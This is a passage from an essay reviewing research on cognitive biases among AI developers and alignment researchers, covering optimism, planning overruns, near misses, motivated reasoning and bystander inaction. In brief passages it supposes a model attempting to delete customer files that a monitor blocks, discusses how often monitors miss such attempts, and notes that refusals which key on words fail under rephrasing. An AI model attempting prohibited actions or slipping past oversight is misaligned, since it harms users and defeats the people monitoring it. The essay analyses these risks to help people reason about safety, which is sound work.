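Questions about rare good events, such as winning a large prize, distinguish real optimism from the statistical artifact. Optimists should say they are more likely than average to experience such events. If the artifact alone explains the results, most people will correctly say they are less likely than average, which looks like pessimism. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the artifact and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

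*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, a review of three decades of research, distinguishes four ways of measuring the bias. It concludes that the statistical criticism mainly affects one of them, the comparison of a whole group with the average person. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing predictions with what later happens, but only when they can observe the outcome.

If one AI company in ten is going to cause a serious accident, the other nine are right to rate their own risk as below average. A survey in which most developers called their company safer than average would be poor evidence of bias. Extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else, so they could underrate that risk only in absolute terms, which comparative questions do not measure.

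Feeling in control might strengthen optimism. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, a meta-analysis of 27 samples, found that people who thought they had more control over an event showed more comparative optimism about it. But Harris and colleagues point out that control gives people real information about their risk. Nonsmokers are right to think they are less likely than average to get lung cancer, and a company that tests its models thoroughly may be right to think it is safer than one that doesn't.

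Critch also expects problems from the mere-exposure effect, the tendency, found in the 208 pooled experiments mentioned earlier, to like familiar things. Developers who work with a system every day might come to feel that it is safe to release. One explanation of the effect is that people are wary of new things and lose that wariness when nothing bad happens.

This argument is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. The experiments measured how much people liked things like pictures or sounds, not how safe they thought a machine was. The affect heuristic could connect the two, since people tend to think things they like are less risky. But a later meta-analysis of 81 articles found that liking rises with exposure only up to a point and then falls. Developers also see their system's failures more often than anyone else does, while the experiments studied neutral exposure.

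### Late projects and failing projects

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Researchers can check for this optimism by comparing predicted completion dates with actual ones. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible.

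| Prediction | Average predicted time | Students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 22 days longer than their best estimate. That figure excludes four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the full delay was larger. Students who predicted a later date did tend to finish later (a correlation of 0.77), so the estimates were informative even though they were too early.

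In later studies, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. People mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken them before. When they did recall missing a deadline, they tended to blame something unusual that would not happen again. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction. Observers instead overestimated how long someone else would take.

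The planning fallacy has better support than the other biases on this list because the evidence for it comes from real work with objective results. Buehler and colleagues cite a study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. The evidence from famous construction projects is harder to interpret. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late at about fifteen times its original budget, but people who promote public projects may deliberately give low estimates to win approval.

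A company that underestimates how long safety testing takes may reach its release date with the testing unfinished, and can then delay the release or cut the tests short. But developers will also underestimate how long the system takes to build, which gives the safety team more time. The planning fallacy makes a bad release more likely only if safety work overruns by more than the rest of the project, or if the company treats the release date as fixed. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students finished 73 percent of their projects on the day of the deadline. A firm deadline therefore gets work handed in, though the survey did not measure the work's quality.

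Some projects should stop altogether, but teams can fall into escalation of commitment, which means continuing to put resources into a failing course of action. Critch fears that a team whose powerful system is hard to align would keep adjusting it instead of switching to a safer design.

*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) describes a child-support computer system that California commissioned for $75.5 million and expected by September 1995. The project went over budget and ran into political trouble, but the state did not cancel it until November 1997, after spending $100 million. Keil and colleagues surveyed auditors of computer projects to find out how common such cases are, and 579 replied. The replies suggest that between 30 and 40 percent of projects escalate to some degree.

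The usual explanation is the sunk cost effect, in which people count money they have already spent as a reason to continue. Suppose a company has spent $900 million on one design and needs another $300 million for a 60 percent chance of making it safe. A new design would cost $400 million and have a 90 percent chance. The $900 million is gone either way, so the company has to decide whether a 30-point increase in the chance of safety is worth an extra $100 million. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology.

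However, the feeling of being nearly finished was the best predictor of escalation in the auditors' replies. Keil and colleagues asked whether the main decision-maker had shown attitudes such as "we have come too far to quit now". A statistical model based on this feeling correctly classified more than 70 percent of the projects that escalated and more than 70 percent of those that did not. If the same is true of AI projects, the pressure to continue would be strongest just before a release, when the team gets the results of its final safety tests.

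The survey's choice of comparison group weakens this finding. One group of auditors described a troubled project that had continued, and the other described a project that had gone smoothly. Managers of a smooth project have no reason to say that they have come too far to quit, so the model may partly reflect trouble rather than escalation. A better comparison would be with troubled projects that managers stopped. The auditors also decided for themselves which projects should have ended, often knowing how the projects had turned out.

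Continuing with a troubled project is sometimes right, as Keil and colleagues acknowledge. An unbiased manager may also carry on because employees have hidden bad news or because canceling the project would damage the manager's own career. An unsafe AI system may be on schedule, within budget and popular with customers, so its developers might never see it as a failing project.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance. It is evidence of danger, but people may notice only that nothing bad happened.

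The O-rings blamed for the Challenger accident are the standard example. Hot gas had eroded these seals on several earlier shuttle flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA officials had taken these flights as a sign that the seals could withstand damage. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he thought the officials had "fooled themselves". In his Challenger appendix, Feynman compared their reasoning to that of someone playing Russian roulette who takes comfort from surviving the first shot. The erosion varied from flight to flight and nobody understood its cause, so nobody could say how bad it might be next time.

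Feynman reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle's record could not justify the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79 percent. At 1 in 100,000, it was almost 100 percent. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right, and the erosion was evidence against their figure.

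Bias may not be the whole explanation. Feynman left open whether managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability for outsiders or believed their own figures. The case also relies on looking back after a disaster, so it has all the hindsight problems described earlier.

Experiments avoid that problem because researchers can vary the outcome and keep everything else the same. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people rated managers well when their project had narrowly escaped failure. The paper argues that people count a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterward, even if the calculated risk has not changed. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a summary of later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. In those experiments, people who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that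 did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazard and took more risks.

How people react to a near miss may depend on their job. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for occupational safety professionals, says the research is "unequivocal" that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. It adds that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings before an accident happens. If AI companies are similar, their safety staff and product managers could draw opposite conclusions from the same incident.

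Suppose an AI company's monitoring software stops a model from deleting a customer's files. This is evidence that the monitor works, but also that the model attempts such things. Before the incident, the company might have thought that models attempt something dangerous in 1 of every 100 projects and that the monitor misses 10 percent of attempts, for a risk of 1 in 1,000 per project. After several blocked attempts, it might reasonably raise the first figure to 4 in 100 and lower the second to 8 percent. The risk is then 3.2 in 1,000, so the company should be more worried than before, even though it should also have more confidence in its monitor.

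A company's incident reports can show whether it has considered only the reassuring evidence. When its monitor catches a model attempting something prohibited, the company should report more than the catch. It would also need to estimate how often its models make such attempts and how many the monitor misses. The number missed is hard to estimate, because attempts that escape the monitor may leave no record.

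### Testing ideas about a model

Alignment researchers can make similar mistakes when they study how a model works, such as running only tests that a favored idea should pass. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fitted. Many guessed that each number had to be two more than the last. They tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, heard that these fitted, and confidently announced their guess. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only about one participant in five got it right at the first attempt.

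Testing more sets like 30, 32, 34 could never have exposed the mistake. The participants needed to try a set that their guess ruled out, such as 1, 2, 10, and see whether it fitted the rule anyway.

A researcher might believe that a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognizes danger. If the model refuses a hundred requests that mention bombs or poison, it may be recognizing danger, or it may only be reacting to particular words. The researcher can test which by disguising a dangerous request in harmless words, or by asking an innocent question that contains the word "poison". A team that skips this step could release a model whose safeguards fail when someone rephrases a request.

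Wason's task makes this habit look worse than it often is. He chose a rule much broader than the obvious guess, so every test that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. If the real rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and discovered the error immediately. Testing cases where an idea should hold is a good way to find out that it is too broad, but it cannot show that the idea is too narrow.

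People also see patterns in random results, especially when the early results are good. In a 1975 experiment that Presson describes, Langer and Roth asked people to predict 30 coin flips and rigged the feedback so that everyone was told they were right 15 times. People whose correct predictions came mostly in the first half rated their ability higher than the others did and remembered more successes. They expected to get 54 of the next 100 flips right, compared with 51 for people whose successes were evenly spread and 49 for those who improved toward the end.

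The differences are small, and chance alone would give 50. When other researchers repeated the experiment, people with early successes did not predict significantly more than 50, while people with early failures predicted significantly fewer. Early results influenced expectations in both versions, but the replication gives stronger evidence that early failures make people too pessimistic than that early successes make them too confident.

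Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations, offers many opportunities for this tendency. A large model has a huge number of internal parts, and a researcher can check many of them for a connection with, say, lying. Suppose a team tests 1,000 possible explanations, of which 20 are true, and accepts 80 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. It will accept 16 true explanations and 49 false ones, so about three quarters of the explanations it accepts will be wrong.

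Researchers who try many explanations of a network's behavior can mistake a chance match for a real finding if they forget how many they tried. This can happen without any psychological bias, but bias could make it worse if they stop checking when an explanation makes a good story. They can protect themselves by testing each explanation on new examples, or by applying the same method to a network with random weights. If the method finds equally convincing explanations there, it is probably finding patterns in noise.

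Safety tests can also be falsely reassuring. If a model behaves dangerously in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a team that examines 500 conversations has a 61 percent chance of seeing no dangerous behavior. Once people have a million conversations a day with the model, the same rate produces about 1,000 dangerous ones daily.

### Choosing what to study

A researcher can test an idea rigorously and still be working on the wrong question. In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized the field for choosing tractable problems over central ones. Researchers can make steady progress on problems they know how to solve, and they or others can mistake this for progress toward making powerful AI safe.

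Roy-Stang and Davies argue that the availability heuristic affects safety researchers before any analysis begins, when they decide which questions to ask and what data to collect. The first ideas they think of are likely to resemble work they already know. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend listing many possible risks before choosing one to study, but they report no trial of this with alignment teams.

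The same pattern could arise without any bias in individual researchers. People who work on easier problems publish more results, and if employers and funders reward publications, those people will get more of the jobs. After some years, most of the field would be working on easier problems.

Choosing a tractable problem is also often sensible, because the value of working on a problem depends on the chance of progress as well as the problem's importance. A modest problem that researchers have a 50 percent chance of solving may be a better choice than one ten times as important that they have a 1 percent chance of solving. Work on current models also produces results that can disprove a theory, which work on hypothetical future systems seldom does.

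Calling the field biased requires a standard for which problems are central, and alignment researchers disagree about that. Those who expect future systems to resemble current ones can reasonably treat today's models as the main problem, while those who expect a sharp change will see much of the same work as a distraction. Whichever group is right, it helps to ask researchers, before they begin, what result would show that their work does not carry over to more capable systems. Those who can name one have a way to find out if it doesn't.

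## Motivated reasoning and accusations of bias

People can make most of the errors described so far even when they do not care what the answer is. The participants in Wason's number task, for example, had no reason to prefer one rule over another. In motivated reasoning, people want a particular answer, and they test unwelcome conclusions more strictly than welcome ones. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who wrote that people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a claim they like, but whether it compels them to believe one they dislike.

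It can be reasonable to ask either whether evidence allows a conclusion or whether it requires one, but choosing between these questions according to the conclusion one prefers is biased. Suppose an engineer who wants to release a model reads two test reports, each based on a small sample. The engineer accepts the favorable report because a small sample is still some evidence, and rejects the unfavorable one because a small sample proves nothing.

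Motivated reasoning overlaps with confirmation bias, the tendency to favor beliefs one already holds. The two usually favor the same conclusion, since people tend to like their own beliefs, but they conflict when someone believes something frightening. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone is inclined to defend that belief but also strongly wants to be wrong.

*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a possible explanation for the bias. People learn to repeat plans that turn out better than expected and drop plans that turn out worse, so someone mauled in lion country will stop planning trips there. If people learned what to see in the same way, they would stop recognizing lions, because seeing one is unpleasant. Reasoning about unpleasant conclusions may sometimes go wrong like this. This explanation is plausible, but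 the evidence that people reason this way comes from other research.

### How two readers of the same evidence drift apart

Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 50 percent chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. They read the same eight reports, four concluding that it is dangerous and four that it is safe. Each report is three times as likely to appear if its conclusion is true as if it is false. A reader who weighs the reports fairly will still be at 50 percent after reading them.

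Ana gives the reports of danger their full weight, treating each as 3 times as likely if its conclusion is true than if it is false. She looks for faults in the opposing reports and treats each of those as only 1.5 times as likely. Each pair of opposing reports therefore multiplies her odds of danger by 3/1.5, or 2. After four pairs, her odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. Ben does the reverse and ends at 6 percent. After another four pairs, they will reach 99.6 percent and 0.4 percent.

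Ana and Ben never ignore a report, and each unwelcome one moves their views slightly in the right direction. Their views still diverge because they discount opposite halves of the evidence, and more evidence widens the gap.

### Taber and Lodge's experiments

The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge looked for this pattern in students who read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Yudkowsky reports that their two experiments, described in a paper from 2000, supported all six of their hypotheses:

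1. People with strong views rate arguments for their own side more highly, even when asked to be objective.
2. They spend more time and effort attacking opposing arguments than supporting ones.
3. When they can choose what to read, they choose sources that agree with them.
4. Reading a balanced set of arguments makes their views more extreme.
5. People with stronger attitudes show all these effects more.
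6. So do people who know more about politics.

The sixth hypothesis matters most for decisions about AI because it implies that experts could be worse than novices at changing their minds. Someone who knows more facts and more kinds of logical error has more ways to reject an unwelcome argument. Yudkowsky feared that teaching people about biases could do the same harm by giving them another objection to use against their opponents.

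In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who previously studied how bias arises in the brain, reviews research on motivated reasoning. In a 2006 paper, Taber and Lodge asked people to write down what they had thought while reading each argument. Those with the strongest views and most knowledge spent 25 to 50 percent longer on arguments they disagreed with. By Herd's account, they had an average of more than six critical thoughts and about half a favorable thought about each of these arguments.

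Later research supports some of the six hypotheses better than others. Herd puts the usual bias in rating evidence at about 8 to 16 percent. A 2009 meta-analysis found that the odds of people choosing an article they agreed with were nearly twice the odds of their choosing one they disagreed with. The evidence on memory is mixed. Some studies find that people remember arguments they agree with about 10 percent better, while others find no difference or the reverse.

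The claim about knowledge has held up less well. Herd reports that findings of greater bias among experts have not replicated, though knowledge and intelligence do not usually reduce the bias either. The idea that contrary evidence strengthens a belief, known as the backfire effect, has also lost support. A study about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq found the effect, but Wood and Porter (2019) did not find it on fairly similar questions. That result does not rule out a drift like Ana and Ben's, because neither of them becomes more confident after an unwelcome report.

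### Motives or different starting beliefs

A person can have good reasons to discount half of the evidence. Suppose Ana thinks that each reassuring report has a 60 percent chance of coming from a source whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss. An honest source reports safety 75 percent of the time if the system is safe and 25 percent of the time if it is not. Allowing for the worthless sources, those figures become 60 percent and 40 percent, so she should treat a reassuring report as 1.5 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not, which is the weight she gave it. An observer who sees only her conclusions cannot tell whether she distrusts the sources for good reason or dislikes what they say.

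Herd describes Little's (2025) formal proof of this point. When researchers know only a proxy for people's motives, such as their political party, any pattern of opinion change that looks motivated could also come from someone with no motive but different prior beliefs. Many of the older experiments have this weakness, because Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to be true.

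A few studies separate motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) gave people a personality test, then randomly assigned them to teams such as "team France" by falsely telling them that they matched that nation's character. The teams therefore started with the same beliefs on average, but the researchers found a small bias in how people judged information.

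In a 2002 experiment, Dawson and colleagues asked people to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about 15 percent properly looked for evidence against the rule when they had no wish to refute it. About 50 percent did when the rule implied that they might die early or supported an unflattering stereotype of them. Evidently, some people were able to test the rule properly but did so only when they wanted it to be false.

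In a third study, Celniker and Ditto (2024) found that people rated the methods of scientific studies lower when the results went against their politics than when they did not know the results. People's preferences had an effect separate from that of their prior beliefs, which the study also measured. Herd concludes that motives probably cause a good part of the bias found in older experiments but not all of it, and acknowledges that the direct evidence is limited.

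### Is it the most important bias for alignment?

When Critch published the overview of biases that might affect AI developers, a reader replied that it omitted the most important ones for alignment, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias. The reader called motivated reasoning "by far the biggest problem in the world" because it polarizes beliefs, and thought its effects were especially large where the right answer is hard to check.

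The second point has some support. Herd cites a 2009 paper in which Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had started from opposing views of expert intuition, agreed on when to trust it. The expert needs a regular environment, plenty of practice, and quick, clear feedback. Chess players have all three, but people who predict what advanced AI will do get little or no feedback, so they can hold a mistaken belief for years.

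Herd also argues that small biases compound. People choose how to frame a question, select evidence, evaluate it and later remember it, and much of their information comes from others who have done the same. Herd estimates how much each stage inflates the odds of a favored belief, multiplies these factors, then reduces the result somewhat because the biases do not always favor the same conclusion. By this estimate, a scientist who reads both sides would have 69 percent confidence in a favored belief that deserves 50 percent, and a typical participant in these studies would have 86 percent.

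Herd stresses that these figures are guesses. Five of the eight factors are not based on direct measurements. For the typical participant, the other three are 1.9 for selecting evidence, 1.12 for evaluating it and 1.1 for remembering it. Multiplied together, they would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 70 percent. Even that calculation is doubtful, because it assumes that people who choose 1.9 times as many articles that support their view end up with odds 1.9 times too high. The error depends on how persuasive the articles are and on whether readers allow for having picked them.

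Nobody has compared motivated reasoning with other biases in alignment researchers, so the claim that it matters most is untested. A large disagreement also doesn't show that motivated reasoning caused it. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and put the risk at about 5 percent. The same year, the alignment researcher Nate Soares listed several things that would all have to go right to avoid one, and put the risk above 90 percent. Both worked for organizations concerned with existential risk, so a shared interest in the danger cannot explain the gap. Herd thinks their opposite framings are linked to their opposite conclusions.

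### What each group has at stake

Developers are the most obvious group to suspect of motivated reasoning. An engineer who decides that a system is too dangerous to build may lose a salary, valuable shares and the respect of colleagues. A sense of mission could be harder to resist than money. If the engineer believes that AI will cure diseases, stopping work looks like a moral failure, and the engineer will examine arguments for stopping more critically than arguments for continuing.

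But critics also accuse developers of having a motive to exaggerate the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. In one version of the argument, this talk attracts investment by making AI seem powerful and lets technology executives dominate discussions of how to regulate it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by some of the same people who invest heavily in AI companies.

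Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that faster development then led to more warnings. They also point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside technology executives, and that many of them did not share the executives' interests.

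A financial motive can explain a developer's reassurances and its warnings equally well, so using the motive to explain both doesn't show whether either is true.

Safety researchers and campaigners, by contrast, have a professional incentive to believe that AI is dangerous. If it turned out to be easy to control, their organizations would lose donors and their expertise would lose much of its value. Herd adds that people can become attached to a theory, to a group, or to seeing themselves as farsighted and willing to face doom. But researchers and campaigners also want to live, and many have families, which gives them a reason not to believe in the danger.

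Critics who study the harms of existing AI systems compete with researchers on existential risk for grants, press coverage and legislators' time. They might accept a weak argument that extinction is impossible because it would free those resources for problems they know to be real. Yet people with quite different interests also argue for focusing on current problems. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of speculative predictions about AI. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the tech industry, holds a similar view, so a listener cannot infer someone's interests from their conclusion alone.

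Fear gives almost everyone a motive for biased reasoning about extinction, whatever their job. Yudkowsky suggested that the prospect of extinction may be so unpleasant that people look harder for reasons why it will not happen than for reasons why it might. This would make people underestimate every existential risk, not just the risk from AI. Other people may find the idea of a coming apocalypse exciting, or take comfort in a danger that gives their work a purpose. The experiments on motivated reasoning do not show which of these feelings is more common or stronger, because none of them involved people making decisions about extinction.

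### How each side explains the other

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied the arguments people make when they disagree about AI. They analyzed two- to three-hour interviews with researchers, executives and other public figures on the Lex Fridman podcast. Their original sample was 463 episodes. A September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493, except two that were unavailable.

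A method called PEEL uses language models to extract the arguments. Two models separately summarize what a guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and a third compares the summaries and writes a final one. The models then use the same process to break each final summary into conclusions and supporting premises. They label each premise as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value judgment, and add any unstated premise the argument needs.

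To find disagreements, the models pair each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one and check whether the same person could hold both. If not, they look for the premises that conflict. They also check which conflicts are roots, meaning that they don't depend on any other conflict.

Two doctoral students checked the results for 30 summaries and accepted 196 of the 200 chains of argument without reservation. However, they compared the arguments with the summaries, so this check could not reveal anything the models had lost or changed when summarizing the interviews.

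On existential risk, the revised version contains 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Truong and colleagues also grouped the supporting arguments by the causal story they tell. A few of these stories explain the other side by its psychology:

| Side making the argument | Explanation of the other side | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | Complacency, self-censorship and denial, because the danger is unsettling and no catastrophe has happened yet | 6 |
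| Optimists | A century of fiction about robot takeovers, and other cultural influences | 2 |
| Optimists | Status anxiety among eminent men who are used to being the smartest people around | 1 |
| Optimists | An error resembling religious belief | 1 |

That makes 6 of the 115 arguments counted for the pessimists (about 5 percent) and 4 of the 101 counted for the optimists (about 4 percent). The difference is too small to be meaningful. Both shares are low, which suggests that guests mostly argued about AI and seldom about each other's biases or motives. But the method extracts conclusions about AI, so it would count a passing remark about an opponent's motives only if the guest used it to support such a conclusion. People may also be more polite in a long recorded interview than online.

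The disagreements were mostly not about values. Truong and colleagues compared how often each type of premise was a root conflict with how often it would be if conflicts simply followed how often speakers used that type. Claims about causes were root conflicts 11.5 percentage points more often than expected, and value judgments 5.4 points less often. For example, the models found three root conflicts between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, all of which people can investigate without deciding which man is in denial. The two disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether countermeasures that worked for earlier technologies can work when the first failure may be fatal.

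One pattern in the study suggests that speakers' interests may affect their conclusions. In the original version, an industry executive's odds of reaching a pessimistic rather than neutral conclusion were about a third lower than an academic's, though chance could explain the difference. In the revised version, people from industry are also less often pessimistic. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would self-selection, since people who think AI is dangerous may avoid jobs building it. Truong and colleagues make no claim about why speakers reason as they do.

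### When an accusation is a mistake

Yudkowsky ended his 2006 chapter by warning readers not to use its contents to attack opponents. He wrote that anyone who wants to accuse an opponent of a psychological error should first show that the opponent has made errors of fact. If there are none, the psychology does not matter. For example, estimating the yearly probability of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record. Calling a novel about a strike a symptom of its author's fear of modern society does not help with that estimate.

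The underlying mistake is the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A safety researcher may believe in a danger because their income depends on it, and the danger may still be real. Swoboda and colleagues are an example. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about risks from AI and so has an interest in defeating the distraction argument. That is a reason to check their reasoning, but a critic would still need evidence that warnings about extinction caused the growth in investment.

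With more than 200 named biases, an accuser can too easily find one that fits. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of seeming to match a given opinion, the chance of at least one match would be 98 percent, whether the opinion was true or false. Most of the biases in this literature, including availability and anchoring, can also shift a judgment in either direction, so an accuser can start with the opinion and pick whichever direction explains it.

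Gerd Gigerenzer, who disputed the standard reading of the Linda problem, argues that psychologists are too ready to see bias where there is none, a habit he calls the "bias bias". The later work on letter frequency and unrealistic optimism, described above, supports him. If researchers can mistake sensible judgment for bias in a controlled experiment, someone diagnosing bias in an opponent from an interview or a social media post will make that mistake more often.

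Yudkowsky's rule is harder to apply to AI than to asteroids. A forecast about something that has never happened can be badly wrong without anyone being able to point to a factual error in it. People can still examine its premises, and some accusations of bias help them do that. Yudkowsky observed that accusing someone of the conjunction fallacy naturally leads to listing the details that make their story less probable. Accusing someone of believing a forecast out of fear gives neither side anything to check.

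### When a charge of bias is informative

People often have to rely on someone else's word, so that person's motives matter. A minister who cannot evaluate a safety test has to decide how much weight to give the company's statement that its model is safe. That weight depends on what the company would have said if the model were dangerous.

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance the model is dangerous. A neutral tester would call a safe model safe 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one safe 20 percent of the time. The company would call a safe model safe 99 percent of the time and a dangerous one safe 80 percent of the time. The table shows what the minister should believe after hearing from one of them.

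| Source | Chance of danger if the source says "safe" | Chance of danger if the source says "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 2% | 64% |
| Company | 8% | 69% |

The company's reassurance lowers the estimated risk only slightly. Still, the minister would be wrong to conclude that the model must be dangerous just because an interested party called it safe. But a warning from the company deserves at least as much weight as one from the neutral tester, because the company would rarely give one about a safe model.

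The same reasoning applies to an organization that campaigns against AI. If it would condemn almost any new model, its warning about this one is weak evidence of danger, but its approval would be strong evidence of safety. In both cases the listener needs to know the source's habits as well as its interests. A company that has delayed its own products after bad test results deserves more trust than its financial interests alone would suggest.

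A statement that seems to go against the speaker's interests may still serve them. Some critics think AI companies benefit from their own warnings, and an employee who resigns in protest may gain fame or a new job. A minister who cannot tell whether a source gains or loses by a statement should not give the source's opinion much more or less weight because of incentives, and should ask for the test data or for a tester whose pay does not depend on the result.

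## Inaction in groups and mistrust between rivals

People who notice a danger may do nothing because the people around them are doing nothing. Psychologists use the term "bystander effect" for the finding that a person is less likely to act in an emergency when others are present. In an experiment by Latané and Darley that Yudkowsky describes, smoke entered a room from under a door. Of the participants who were alone, 75 percent left to report it. When three participants sat together, someone reported it only 38 percent of the time. When a participant sat with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke, the participant reported it only 10 percent of the time, even though the room became hazy.

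The drop in the groups of three is larger than it looks, because any of the three people could have reported the smoke. If each had acted independently and been as likely to report it as a person alone (75 percent), at least one would have done so 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.25³). If members did act independently, the groups' figure of 38 percent means that each one's chance of reporting the smoke fell to about 15 percent.

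### Two reasons for doing nothing

One explanation for inaction in groups is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else could. The other is pluralistic ignorance. People who are unsure whether something is an emergency check how others are reacting while trying to look calm themselves. Each then takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

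The smoke experiment points to pluralistic ignorance, because participants could see one another's faces and the smoke threatened them personally, so leaving someone else to respond was not obviously in their interest. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had participants overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Participants believed either that nobody else could hear it or that one or four others, whom they could not see, were also listening. Those who thought others were listening felt less responsible and were slower to report the seizure. By Yudkowsky's figures, 85 percent of people helped when they thought they were alone, and 31 percent when they thought there were five bystanders.

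However, the 31 percent rate is for one person who believes that four others are listening. If five people each had that chance of helping and acted independently, at least one would help 84 percent of the time, so the victim would be about as likely to get help as with a single bystander. In the smoke experiment, groups were much less likely to report the smoke than a person alone. For an existential risk, the chance that anyone in the group acts matters more than any individual's chance of acting, so pluralistic ignorance is more worrying than diffusion of responsibility.

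Later research supports the effect on individuals. *The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis covering more than 7,700 participants, found that bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average, but did not reduce it in some dangerous emergencies.

Outside the laboratory, someone usually helps. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim in 90.9 percent of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10 percent. Most individuals still did not intervene. On average, 16 people were present and fewer than four stepped in.

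### Worry inside AI companies

Yudkowsky suggested that pluralistic ignorance might help explain why so few people work on existential risk. Someone who asks why nobody else is responding may be judging the danger by other people's reactions, as participants in the smoke experiment did.

A slow and disputed risk resembles the smoke more than the street fights. Anyone can see that two people are fighting, and one bystander may be able to separate them. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI is an emergency, and uncertainty makes people look to others for guidance. An employee who raises the alarm also can't stop a release alone. But people have months or years to ask one another what they think, which should make pluralistic ignorance easier to overcome. No experiment has tested the effect over such a long period.

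A recent report on two AI companies shows what inaction in groups might look like. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

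OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of one model to improve security. Both companies described taking some action, so this is not simply a case of inaction. Mills also did not conduct a survey, and people who talk to a reporter about their fears may be more worried than their colleagues.

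Even if most employees do have these doubts, this is pluralistic ignorance only if they also wrongly believe that their colleagues don't share them. The debates that Mills describes suggest that many know their colleagues have doubts too. A company could check by asking its staff in an anonymous survey whether they think a model is safe to release, and what percentage of their colleagues they think would say yes. If only 40 percent think the model is safe but the average guess is 80 percent, publishing the result could change what people are willing to say.

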